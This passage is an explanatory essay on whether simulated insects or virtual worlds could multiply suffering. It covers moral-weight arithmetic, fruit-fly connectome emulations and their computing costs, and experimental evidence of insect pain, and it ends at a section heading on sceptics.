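# Does simulating insects or whole worlds multiply suffering? Brain size, level of detail and the cost of computing

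## What would it mean for a simulation to multiply suffering?

A computer simulation of an animal is a program whose behaviour follows that of the real animal. Neuroscientists have built such programs for worms, flies and parts of the mouse brain, mostly to learn how nervous systems work. Nobody has shown that any of these programs feels anything. But if one could suffer, computing power would limit the number of sufferers, rather than food and living space, and a large computer might hold a great many. How much suffering that would amount to is mainly a question in ethics and the philosophy of mind, though answering it also takes some neuroscience and arithmetic. Insects are a common example because their nervous systems are small enough to simulate with little computing power, and because so many insects already exist.

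Suppose someone owns one large computer. She could use all of it to simulate a single honeybee, including the chemistry of every synapse (the junctions between neurons). She could instead simulate a vast number of crude bees, each little more than a set of rules for foraging and fleeing. Or she could simulate a patch of meadow, including the spiders that eat the bees and the worms in the soil. All three programs would use the same amount of electricity, but they may not produce the same amount of suffering. Two people who agree about all the engineering can still disagree about which program is worst. One thinks only the detailed bee has anything like a mind, while the other goes by the number of animals and worries about the crude bees. The meadow is harder for both to judge, since much of the computing may go to simulating soil and air, which feel nothing.

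### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that a civilisation with enough computing power could simulate its own ancestors, including their minds. He assumed that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious if the program copied the processes of a brain in enough detail, for example synapse by synapse. He estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations (10^33 is a one followed by 33 zeros), and that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations every second. Such a computer could run the simulation by using at most about a millionth of its capacity for one second. Bostrom wanted to know whether people alive now are likely to be living in such a simulation, and he mentioned suffering only as a reason why an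 advanced civilisation might ban the practice.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagined someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. There is a strong moral reason not to make the copy if it adds another painful experience, but there seems to be nothing wrong with making it if it doesn't. Bostrom argued that it does add one. He treated experience as coming in amounts, including fractions of a whole experience in some odd cases where a computer is partly divided in two.

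Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes on how to reduce suffering, extended the question to animals. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he asks whether insects, digital minds and simulations deserve concern, and concludes that a broad class of minds does, provided they run the right algorithms. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, describes "virtual wildlife". Future people who love nature might build a virtual world with rocks, trees and wild animals, and give the animals lifelike digital brains for realism. Those animals would consciously suffer when something ate them. Even a simulated living room might contain an insect that flies into a hot lamp. Simulations might also be run for science. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines a superintelligence that simulates evolution repeatedly on different kinds of planets,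 creating many copies of wild animals that mostly die in pain soon after birth.

In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that assesses animal charities, Tomasik writes that digital non-human minds may come to outweigh all biological animals by many orders of magnitude. The philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, relay a similar warning that digital suffering could quickly swamp all the suffering in the planet's biological history, because software is easy to copy and electronic circuits run much faster than neurons. Neither claim is based on a count. Tomasik speaks of "far-future speculations", and Mogensen and colleagues allow that digital minds might be created but remain curiosities with little commercial use.

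### Insects, programs and feelings

A programmer can film moths circling a lamp, fit a rule for how sharply they turn, and produce flight paths that nobody can tell from real ones. This is a simulation, and it contains nothing like a moth's brain. An emulation is a simulation that also reproduces the inner causes of the behaviour, down to a stated level of detail. An emulation of the moth would compute the activity of its neurons, and that activity would produce the circling. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but they contrast the two terms instead of treating emulation as a kind of simulation, and they reserve "simulation" for models that need not reproduce the inner causes.

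Level of detail means the smallest thing a model represents, which in a fly model could be a brain region, a neuron, a molecule or, in principle, a single atom. In practice, models can be detailed in some ways and not others. Zanichelli and colleagues grade them separately on their wiring, the share of neurons they include, the variety of cell types, how far connections change with learning, chemical signalling and resolution in time. So a fly model may have the true wiring diagram and still treat all its neurons as identical simple switches.

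Fidelity, which is how closely the model matches the original animal, is different from detail. A locust model could include every ion channel of every neuron but use guesses for most of the values. It might jump at the wrong moments, while a much coarser model, tuned on recordings from real locusts, predicts the jumps well. More detail requires more computing power, but fidelity depends on measurements of the living animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard the lack of data as the more fundamental limit at present.

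This vocabulary doesn't cover feeling, and Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their review. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A cockroach that runs from a hot plate has a working escape response, but it is sentient only if some of its experiences, perhaps of the heat, feel good or bad to it. Philosophers distinguish sentience from consciousness in the broader sense, which requires only that there is something it is like to be the animal. Mogensen and colleagues point out that a digital mind might be conscious but incapable of pleasant or unpleasant experience. A simulated cockroach of that sort would sense the hot plate without finding it unpleasant.

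Moral weight is how much one individual's suffering counts compared with another's, often with a human set at 1. If a bee has a moral weight of 0.01, then a hundred bees in distress matter as much as one human in comparable distress. An individual's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at a given time. A bee capable of something like agony has a wider range than one whose worst possible moment is faintly unpleasant. Some estimates use the welfare range as the moral weight, but a person might grant that a bee's agony is as strong as a human's and still hold that it counts for less. Moral weights can also exceed 1. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss artificial minds whose claims on resources would be stronger than any human's.

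### The total as a product

For one kind of animal in one simulation, the expected quantity of suffering is

S = N × p × w × i × t

where N is the number of subjects, p the probability that each is sentient, w the moral weight of each, i the average intensity of its suffering, and t how long the suffering lasts as the subject feels it. For a meadow, one works this out for each kind of creature and adds up the results. Pleasures do not enter, so a simulation could score high on S and still contain many good moments.

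As a hypothetical example, suppose a million simulated flies each have a 1% chance of being sentient (p) and a moral weight of 0.001 (w), and suffer for ten days at an average of a tenth of the worst they can feel. The product is 10, equivalent to one human suffering for ten days at the worst a human can feel. A tenfold change in any factor changes the result tenfold, and few people would claim that their guess at p or w is accurate to within a factor of ten.

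If the moral weight comes from the welfare range, the intensity has to be a share of the fly's own range, as it is in the example. Measuring the fly's pain on a human scale and then multiplying by the moral weight counts the fly's small capacity for pain twice. The expected total of 10 can also mislead, because a million copies of one program are presumably all sentient or all not, so p applies to all of them together. There is a 99% chance that the total is zero and a 1% chance that it is 1,000.

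People dispute every factor. Even the count, N, depends on whether Bostrom is right that a copied brain has its own experience. On p, some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, while *Why digital minds could be a big deal* puts the probability that AI systems that matter morally for their own sake are possible at roughly 70%. That figure concerns whether any such system is possible, so it doesn't estimate p for a given simulated fly. Moral weight may or may not grow with brain size.

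There is no agreed way to measure the intensity of suffering in a program. A programmer could give a simulated ant a variable called "pain" and set it to infinity, since standard computer arithmetic has a symbol for that. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a similar puzzle about infinite pleasure. Tomasik replies on Reducing Suffering that the symbol alone would not do much, because a brain has to do a lot of work to generate a feeling, and the amount of feeling presumably depends on the amount of work. He calls this very speculative. It is hard to be more certain at the moment because, as Mogensen and colleagues observe, few theories of pleasant and unpleasant experience are specific enough to yield a test for machines.

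A minute sometimes feels much longer than it is. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen raises the possibility that small animals with a fast metabolism, or digital persons, experience the passage of time very differently from humans. If so, t could differ greatly between two simulated insects that each run for an hour of clock time.

Multiplying by N also assumes that suffering adds up across individuals, which some philosophers deny. If it does, enough mildly distressed ants together suffer more than one ant in agony.

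### Neurons and populations

Estimating brain sizes and population sizes requires fewer philosophical assumptions than estimating the other inputs. In the table, "common estimate" marks a round figure widely used by biologists or demographers.

| Quantity | Rough figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Neurons in a fruit fly | 140,000 | common estimate |
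| Neurons in a honeybee | 1 million | common estimate |
| Neurons in a mouse | 100 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Neurons in a human | 86 billion | common estimate |
| Insects alive now | 10^19 | common estimate |
| Nematodes (roundworms of all species) alive now | 10^20 to 10^21 | common estimate |
| Humans alive now | 8 billion | common estimate |

The insect figure is soft. Some estimates put all land arthropods together, mites and spiders included, at only 10^18.

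Even so, the table shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of moral weight. Insects outnumber humans by more than a billion to one. Weighting each animal by its neuron count, with the fruit fly as the typical insect, reduces that ratio to about two thousand to one. There are ten to a hundred times as many nematodes as insects, but insects have more neurons in total. The same choice of measure arises for simulated worms and flies.

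### More than what?

"Multiply" is Tomasik's word, and it has two readings.

On one reading, a simulation multiplies suffering if it leads to more suffering than there would have been without it. The virtual meadow meets this standard if even one creature in it suffers, because those creatures exist only while the program runs. A simulation that replaces living animals may not. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who hope to test treatments on emulated brains and so reduce trials in living subjects. If a simulated mouse is used in place of a real one and suffers less than the real one would have, total suffering falls.

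On the other reading, which is much harder to satisfy, a simulation multiplies suffering if it contains more suffering than the same mass of living animals would. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can now run a nervous system on the scale of an insect's, with simplified neurons. Such a processor weighs roughly a kilogram, as much as about a million fruit flies. If it runs one fly, it falls short by a factor of a million, even on the generous assumption that the simulated fly suffers as much as a real one. To match the living flies, it would have to run far more flies or run them far faster.

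Tomasik expects future computers to multiply suffering because they could use far more energy than life does. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and computers could harvest much more. Unless suffering is exceedingly rare among the computations they run, more computing probably means more suffering. Much of this argument relies on sunlight and rock that living things never use. Lifeless rock holds no suffering, so any suffering in computers made from it would add to the total. Whether computers would also produce more suffering per kilogram than animals do depends on how many operations a suffering mind needs. For the human brain alone, the estimates that Bostrom cites differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second.

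## How much of an insect has been simulated, and what does it take to run one?

Neuroscientists have simulated the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, more completely than any other insect. In 2024 a group published a working model of almost every neuron in its brain, and by October 2026 another model also included the nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord. One cheap chip can run the larger model at about the speed of a living fly. Both models are crude, since every neuron follows the same short equation and the connections never change. Most of the expense was in mapping the wiring, which took years of work on dead flies.

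### From a dead fly to a wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Nobody can make one without killing the animal. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections typically 30 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image them with an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points much closer than 250 nanometres, so it would blur together synapses, which are a few hundred nanometres across, and the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50. Software aligns the electron microscope images and follows each neuron from one section to the next.

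People have to check the software's tracing because a mistake in a single image can cut a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a nerve fibre one millimetre long, which runs through 50,000 images if the sections are 20 nanometres apart. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the time needed to proofread one fly neuron at 20 to 30 minutes. For 140,000 neurons, that is about 47,000 to 70,000 hours, or roughly 23 to 35 years of full-time work for one person. A mouse neuron has many more branches and can take 40 hours or longer.

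The first connectome, of a roundworm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Schons puts recent projects on small animals at about $100 per neuron. He also describes a Google tracing program that reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

A model of a circuit needs more than a list of which neurons connect, because some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, and others inhibit it. The effect depends on the neurotransmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Electron microscope images contain little direct information about chemistry, so modellers have to infer the transmitter and, from that, whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

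Modellers estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. If one neuron makes 30 synapses onto another, the connection gets a weight of 30, or −30 if it is inhibitory. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* that most weights in the fly brain are between −100 and 100 and many are just 1 or −1, though they range from −2,405 to 1,897. Nobody has measured the electrical strength of all these connections in a living fly. There is some evidence that anatomy is a fair guide to strength. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength, but the fly model counts synapses and ignores their size.

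### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome of the adult fly brain into a running program. The map contained more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (later descriptions round the neurons to 140,000). Theirs is a point-neuron model, which treats each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Two quantities describe the state of a neuron at any moment, and they change as follows:

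dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τ₁

dg/dt = −g / τ₂

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, v₀ is the voltage at rest, which the model sets to zero, and g is the input still acting on the neuron from recent signals. All three are in millivolts. The constant τ₁ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage follows its input and leaks away, and τ₂ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. When v rises above 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, v and g drop to zero, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. The signal reaches every connected neuron after 1.8 milliseconds and raises that neuron's g by 0.275 millivolts times the weight of the connection, or lowers it if the weight is negative.

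A computer applies these rules in small steps, usually 0.1 milliseconds long. At each step, v moves 1/200 of the way towards g, and g loses 1/50 of its value. The program also checks whether v has passed the threshold.

Suppose a resting neuron receives one signal through 100 synapses. Its g jumps to 27.5 millivolts, but g decays faster than v can respond, so v rises for about nine milliseconds, peaks at 4.3 millivolts and falls without the neuron firing. If two such signals arrived together, v would peak at 8.7 millivolts, more than enough to make the neuron fire. By the same arithmetic, a single signal needs about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Few connections are that strong, so a neuron in this model usually fires only when several others have fired within a few milliseconds of one another.

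Shiu and colleagues fitted only one constant, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. With a higher value, activity would spread further from the neurons where it starts and take longer to die out.

### What the model predicted in living flies

To simulate a sensation, an experimenter picks some sensory neurons and makes them fire. Wang and colleagues repeated one of the original tests, in which about 20 sugar-sensing neurons fire at random moments, 150 times a second on average. The program then runs for one simulated second and records which other neurons fire and how often. Because the model has no muscles, "movement" in this kind of test means that motor neurons, the cells that control muscles, fire.

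Shiu and colleagues used such runs to make predictions about real flies. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the neurons that fired matched those that respond to taste in living flies and that a fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the model's feeding region to see which ones made motor neurons fire. They tested these predictions by studying flies' behaviour and by using optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on. The results supported the model. It also predicted how several tastes interact, including pleasant and unpleasant ones. When the researchers activated the model's touch-sensing neurons, the small circuit that a fly uses to groom its antennae became active.

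This is a lot to get from a wiring diagram and one fitted number. It suggests that for short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, much of what one needs to know is the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits.

The sugar test is less informative about the rest of the brain. When Wang and colleagues ran it, only about 0.3% of the neurons fired. The model has no background activity, so any neuron that the sugar signal did not reach stayed silent, unlike in a living brain. Schons notes that the test also involved no flying, socialising, learning or singing. The other 99.7% of the neurons were in the program, but the test did not show whether they would behave like a fly's if activated.

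The model is a coarse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for emulation on the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and it includes the diversity of cell types. A model probably falls short of that standard if all its neurons share the same constants and differ only in their wiring and the sign of their output.

### Bodies and nerve cords

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly in a virtual body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, holds shares in the company. Eon claims that a brain model was producing the body's behaviour, but scientists have published only separate parts in journals: the 2024 brain model, and several simulated fly bodies that walk or fly in a physics program.

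To connect a brain model to a simulated body, researchers have to decide which neurons' activity counts as a command to walk, and how that command becomes a force at each joint of six legs. One way is to train a separate controller to walk and have the brain model only start, stop and steer it. A video of the result could look very lifelike even if the simulated neurons contributed little to the movement of the legs. To judge such a demonstration, one would have to disconnect or scramble the brain model and see how much of the behaviour remains.

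The 2024 model also leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings, because the connectome it was built from did not include it. Berg and colleagues have since mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system. Their connectome, MaleCNS, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 after an earlier release in 2025. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) used it to build a point-neuron model with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. (A connection here is a pair of linked neurons, however many synapses they share.) In principle, one can now follow a signal from the fly's eye through the brain and down to the neurons that move a leg, but Ye lists the motor pathways as future work.

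### What these models leave out

The most obvious omission is the true strength of the synapses, which the models replace with a count. The models also lack most neuromodulators and hormones, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A starved fly reacts to sugar differently from a well-fed one, but the equations above cannot represent this difference. The weights are also fixed, so the simulated fly cannot learn. A real fly that has met a smell together with an electric shock will avoid the smell afterwards, whereas the model would respond to it the same way every time.

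The simulations have other, less obvious gaps. Neurons can connect through gap junctions, direct electrical contacts only about two nanometres wide, which the usual images are too coarse to show. Point neurons lack the branches in which a real neuron's signals interact before reaching the cell body. The simulations also leave out glia, cells that are not neurons but affect how neurons work.

Nobody knows which of these omissions matter. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers should find out by adding details one at a time and checking whether predictions improve. For that, researchers would need recordings of the activity of every neuron in an animal, which no one has managed for any species. The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half of its 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the same work, nevertheless says that emulations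 of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

### What it costs to run a fly

Running the existing models is cheap by comparison. The table gives the time that three systems need for one second of a fly's life.

| System | Neurons | Connections | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2, ordinary simulation software | 140,000 | 15 million | 4.4 to 14 seconds |
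| 12 Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 | 15 million | 0.054 to 5.8 seconds |
| One programmable chip (Ye) | 166,700 | 25.6 million | 0.87 seconds on average |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who ran the female brain both ways. The low end of each range comes from the sugar test, in which almost all neurons were silent. For the high end, they made every neuron fire 40 times a second. Ordinary software takes only three times as long in the second case, because it spends much of its time updating neurons whether or not they are active.

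Loihi 2 is an experimental Intel chip that keeps its memory next to its computing circuits and sends messages only when a neuron fires. In the sugar test it ran more than 80 times faster than ordinary software, but when every neuron fired 40 times a second, it was only a little more than twice as fast.

To fit the fly brain onto the chips, Wang and colleagues had to reduce the memory its connections used. One neuron in the fly brain receives connections from 10,356 others, and a core of the chip has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Many of those connections have identical weights, so the researchers let all the senders with the same weight share one entry in memory. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. The method only works because the weights never change. A simulated fly that could learn would need a separate entry for every connection,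 and probably more chips.

Ye used cheaper hardware, a single low-cost chip whose circuits the user can rearrange (a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA). His paper is a preprint submitted for publication, so reviewers may not have checked it yet. He fed handwritten digits to 3,335 neurons of the visual system for 100 milliseconds at a time. The chip ran 2,000 of these 100-millisecond windows slightly faster than real time, taking 86.83 milliseconds per window on average and never more than 93.05.

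The margin is small, and brighter images exceeded it. Of 28 artificial test patterns, five took longer than 100 milliseconds at least some of the time. A constantly white image averaged 108.12 milliseconds. When Ye showed one white image after every nine black ones, the windows with white images peaked at 117.03 milliseconds. White images take longer because they make more neurons fire, which gives the chip more messages to deliver.

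The test also shows that running speed is a poor measure of fidelity. Ye trained a separate classifier to identify the digit from the activity of 554 of the neurons, and it was right 87% of the time. No fly does this, and a good score is not evidence that the network works like a fly's nervous system. To save memory, Ye also stored each neuron's state in a compressed form. Only about 42% of the individual firings in this version exactly matched those in the uncompressed one, although the overall level of activity rose and fell in almost the same way (a correlation above 0.99). The two versions had the same wiring and the same equation but produced different histories for most of their neurons, and neither history has been compared with that of a living fly.

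### More detail and larger brains

Costs rise steeply as a model becomes more detailed. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating the human brain, with a table of the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Their figures, in operations per second for a brain running in real time, were:

| What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
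| Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 10^22 |
| The above, with the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| The above, with the amounts of proteins | 10^26 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The positions of protein complexes within the cell | 10^30 |

The table's last row, for the random behaviour of single molecules, went up to 10^43. The table is now mainly of historical interest, but the uncertainty remains. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the span from 10^15 to 10^30 and call hardware requirements radically uncertain, because nobody knows which level of detail a faithful emulation needs.

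Simulating a single neuron also takes more computation as the model becomes more detailed. A point neuron like those in the fly models takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which reproduces the shape of each electrical pulse by computing the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments to represent its branches multiplies the number of operations by roughly the number of compartments. Two to five compartments seem to be enough for many purposes, but some models have thousands.

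Not counting synapses, these figures give at most 7 billion operations per second for a fly with 166,700 point neurons. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, at a thousand operations per millisecond each, would need about 170 billion, or about 800 billion with five compartments per neuron. A thousand compartments per neuron would need 170 trillion, about the most a single modern graphics processor can perform. Simulating individual atoms takes far more computing, and even the fastest machines usually follow a patch of membrane for no more than a few millionths of a second.

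Costs also rise with the size of the brain. For larger animals Zanichelli and colleagues made estimates for both simple and moderately detailed neurons:

| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 10^8 to 10^9 (scaled) | 5 to 9 megabytes (scaled) |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 (scaled) | 2 to 4 gigabytes (scaled) |
| Mouse | 70 million | 10^14, or 5 to 10 × 10^15 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
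| Human | 86 billion | 10^19 | 1 to 3 petabytes |

The values marked "scaled" are rough estimates based on the computing and memory requirements they give for each mouse neuron, 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes. These estimates are probably too high for the fly, whose neurons have about 350 synapses each, compared with some 3,000 in the mouse. They still fit their conclusion that one graphics processor could simulate a worm or a fly. Schons estimates that a mouse would need about 20 such processors and a human about 20,000, even with the simplest model neurons.

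The two figures for the mouse are far apart. The lower one is from the text of the report and the higher one from its website. The gap may come from different ways of counting synapses. Updating 3,000 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, at three or four operations each, takes about 100 million operations per second for every neuron, or 7 × 10^15 per second for 70 million neurons. If the program computes a synapse only when a signal passes through it, it avoids most of these operations. The computation needed to simulate a mouse can therefore vary by a factor of 50 or more depending on how a programmer writes the update, even if the model represents exactly the same things. This makes it hard to infer the number of simulated animals from the number of computers.

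### Memory is the bottleneck

To update one point neuron, a processor must fetch the neuron's state from memory, perform about ten operations and write the new state back. The arithmetic takes little time, so the simulation's speed depends mostly on how fast data moves between memory and the processor.

On Ye's chip, the uncompressed state of each neuron takes 41 bits, so 166,700 neurons take 6.83 million bits, but the chip has room for only 6.27 million. The connection to the separate memory next to the chip is too slow to keep the states there. Fetching and returning all of them 10,000 times a second means moving about 17 gigabytes per second, almost seven times what the connection can carry, so Ye compressed the states. He also had to change how the chip handles a neuron that fires. Some neurons send signals to as many as 11,200 others, and writing a separate message for each receiver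 would have overwhelmed the memory, so the chip stores one short record for the sender and looks up the receivers when the signal is due.

A second problem with larger brains is communication between processors. A human brain has around 10^15 synapses by Wang and colleagues' figure, so even at one byte each the weights fill a petabyte, which no single processor can hold. The neurons have to be spread over thousands of processors, and whenever a neuron fires, its signal may have to travel to many of them. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 120 times slower than real time. According to Schons, the processors spent much of the run waiting for one another's messages. The group had also reduced the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the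 real number, and estimated the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual neurons.

Faster processors alone won't remove the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years over recent decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold, the speed of moving data in and out of memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of moving it between chips 1.4-fold. The amount of memory has also lagged, growing only 540-fold between a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 and the American machine El Capitan, while processing power grew about 42,000-fold. Chips like Loihi 2 partly avoid this problem by sending signals only when neurons fire, but the fly runs show that much of that advantage is lost when the whole brain is active.

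### An estimate for one fly

A rough figure for the arithmetic in one point-neuron fly follows from the numbers above. It is an estimate and not a measurement:

166,700 neurons × 10,000 steps per second × 10 operations per step ≈ 2 × 10^10 operations per second

The ten operations are the few multiplications and additions in the two equations, plus the check against the threshold. The result is somewhat above the 7 billion given earlier for point neurons because steps of 0.1 milliseconds are finer than those assumed for that range. This count excludes delivering signals between neurons. If every neuron fired 40 times a second, about a billion signals would cross the 25.6 million connections each second, adding comparatively little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic.

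One of the graphics processors in current AI clusters performs about 10^15 simple operations per second, enough arithmetic to run some 50,000 of these flies at once in real time. But it can move only about 3,000 gigabytes of data per second, and each fly needs 17, so it could run fewer than 200. A careful programmer could raise that number by keeping more of the flies' states on the processor itself, or by compressing them as Ye did. Even 50,000 is far fewer than the million or so living flies that weigh as much as the processor.

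## Could a simulated insect suffer?

Simulating thousands of flies adds nothing to the world's suffering if none of the simulated flies can feel. Whether they can depends on whether living insects suffer and, if so, whether a program that copies their nervous systems also copies the suffering. Someone can be sure that a bee feels pain and still be sure that no computer ever will. Biologists have run many experiments on living insects, but the dispute about programs is mostly philosophical, and experiments have done little to address it.

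### What would count as evidence of pain

Biologists distinguish pain from nociception, which is the detection of damaging heat, pressure or chemicals, along with the reflexes that follow. A person pulls their hand off a hot stove before feeling the burn, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. An insect that jerks away from a flame has shown only nociception. Evidence of pain has to come from signs that the insect's brain uses information about damage in ways that accompany pain in humans.

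In 2020 the British government asked Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to find out which invertebrates it should treat as sentient. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* describes how his team arrived at eight criteria, which led to legal recognition for octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters in 2022. In plain words, the criteria are:

1. The animal has nociceptors, neurons that respond to damaging stimuli.
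2. It has brain regions that combine information from several senses.
3. The nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to damage.
5. It weighs damage against reward.
6. It protects or tends an injured part of its body in a flexible way.
7. It learns to associate damage with other events.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or puts a value on them.

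Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied these criteria to six orders of insects. Some of the same researchers say in Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, that the review covered more than 300 studies. It counted a criterion as met only if the evidence gave high or very high confidence. For adult insects the results were:

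| Order | Criteria met | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | strong |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | strong |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 3 to 4 | substantial |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 to 4 | substantial |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 to 4 | substantial |
| Beetles | fewer than 3 | weaker |

Crabs and their relatives, which British law now protects, had met five criteria. The score measures how much good evidence exists, and geneticists have studied the fruit fly for over a century, which helps explain why flies rank above bees, despite bees' fame for learning. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so the beetles' low score mostly reflects a lack of studies. A high score doesn't mean more intense pain, though one reader of the *Short research summary*, a forum post about the review, at first read the table that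 way. The researchers replied that they had kept Birch's framework almost unchanged so that people could compare insects with crabs and octopuses.

### Hot feeders and burnt antennae

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees drink from feeders that were either unheated or heated to 55 °C. The bees could tell the two kinds apart by colour, and the strength of the sugar solution varied. When the unheated feeders held strong sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the sugar in the unheated feeders became weaker, the bees fed more from the hot ones. They were using colours they had learned, so the choice drew on memory and involved the brain. This counts against the explanation that sugar simply dulls the nerves that detect heat, without the bees weighing anything.

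In the other experiment, described in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) touched one of a bee's antennae with a probe heated to 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees did after the touch of an unheated probe. This matters because biologists had long said that insects ignore their injuries. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) noted that nobody had reported grooming directed at an injured part, and called for tests of whether bees trade off harm against other needs. Experiments have now found both behaviors in bumblebees.

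In the 2017 paper's own experiment, by contrast, injured honeybees did not shift towards morphine. The researchers either clipped something tight to a leg or removed a foot, then offered the bees plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Bees that had lost a foot drank more of both, perhaps because healing takes energy. This is one of the few direct tests of the last criterion in an insect, but the negative result is hard to interpret because morphine may do little to relieve a bee's pain, even if bees feel it.

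For simulations, the fruit fly is the more relevant animal. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that flies still avoid a smell 24 hours after it was paired once with an electric shock. They can also learn when there is a gap between the cue and the shock, which requires them to remember the cue until the shock arrives. In people, this kind of learning seems to go along with awareness of the connection. In 2022, researchers at UC San Diego put flies in a virtual-reality arena, watched such a memory form and fade in their brains, and found that a distraction could disrupt it. They described the abilities involved as attention, working memory and something like conscious awareness. These findings don't establish that flies are aware, because a computer can also hold a cue in memory for a few seconds without being aware of anything.

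Injury also makes flies more sensitive for a long time. In 2019 a group led by Greg Neely at the University of Sydney removed one leg each from some flies and let the wounds heal. Afterwards the flies tried to escape from warmth that uninjured flies tolerated. The group traced the change to a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, so the result is evidence of lasting sensitivity but not necessarily of anything felt in the brain.

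### An argument from anatomy

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that in vertebrates the basic capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and nearby structures rather than on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which is so large in humans. Part of the evidence is that some children born with almost no cortex smile, show distress and respond to familiar people. In Barron and Klein's account, the midbrain combines information about the surroundings with information about the body's position and needs. This produces a single model of the animal in its world, which the animal uses to decide what to do next.

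Insects have no midbrain of this kind, but their brains have structures that do a similar job. In fruit flies, for instance, a ring of neurons keeps track of which way the animal is facing. Barron and Klein concluded that insects probably have experiences too. They excluded roundworms, whose nervous systems do not seem to build such a model.

Brian Key, Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman rejected the argument's starting point in a published reply. They held that human feeling depends on the cortex, and that behaviour in children without one doesn't show that the children feel anything. The second half of the argument has a weakness too, because a self-driving car performs a similar function. It combines sensor readings into a model of itself among other vehicles and uses the model to choose its next move, yet few people think it has experiences. Anyone who thinks such a function is enough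 in a fly has to explain why it isn't enough in a car, or accept that it is. Even if Barron and Klein are right, they have argued only for experience in general, which falls short of sentience.

### What sceptics make of the evidence

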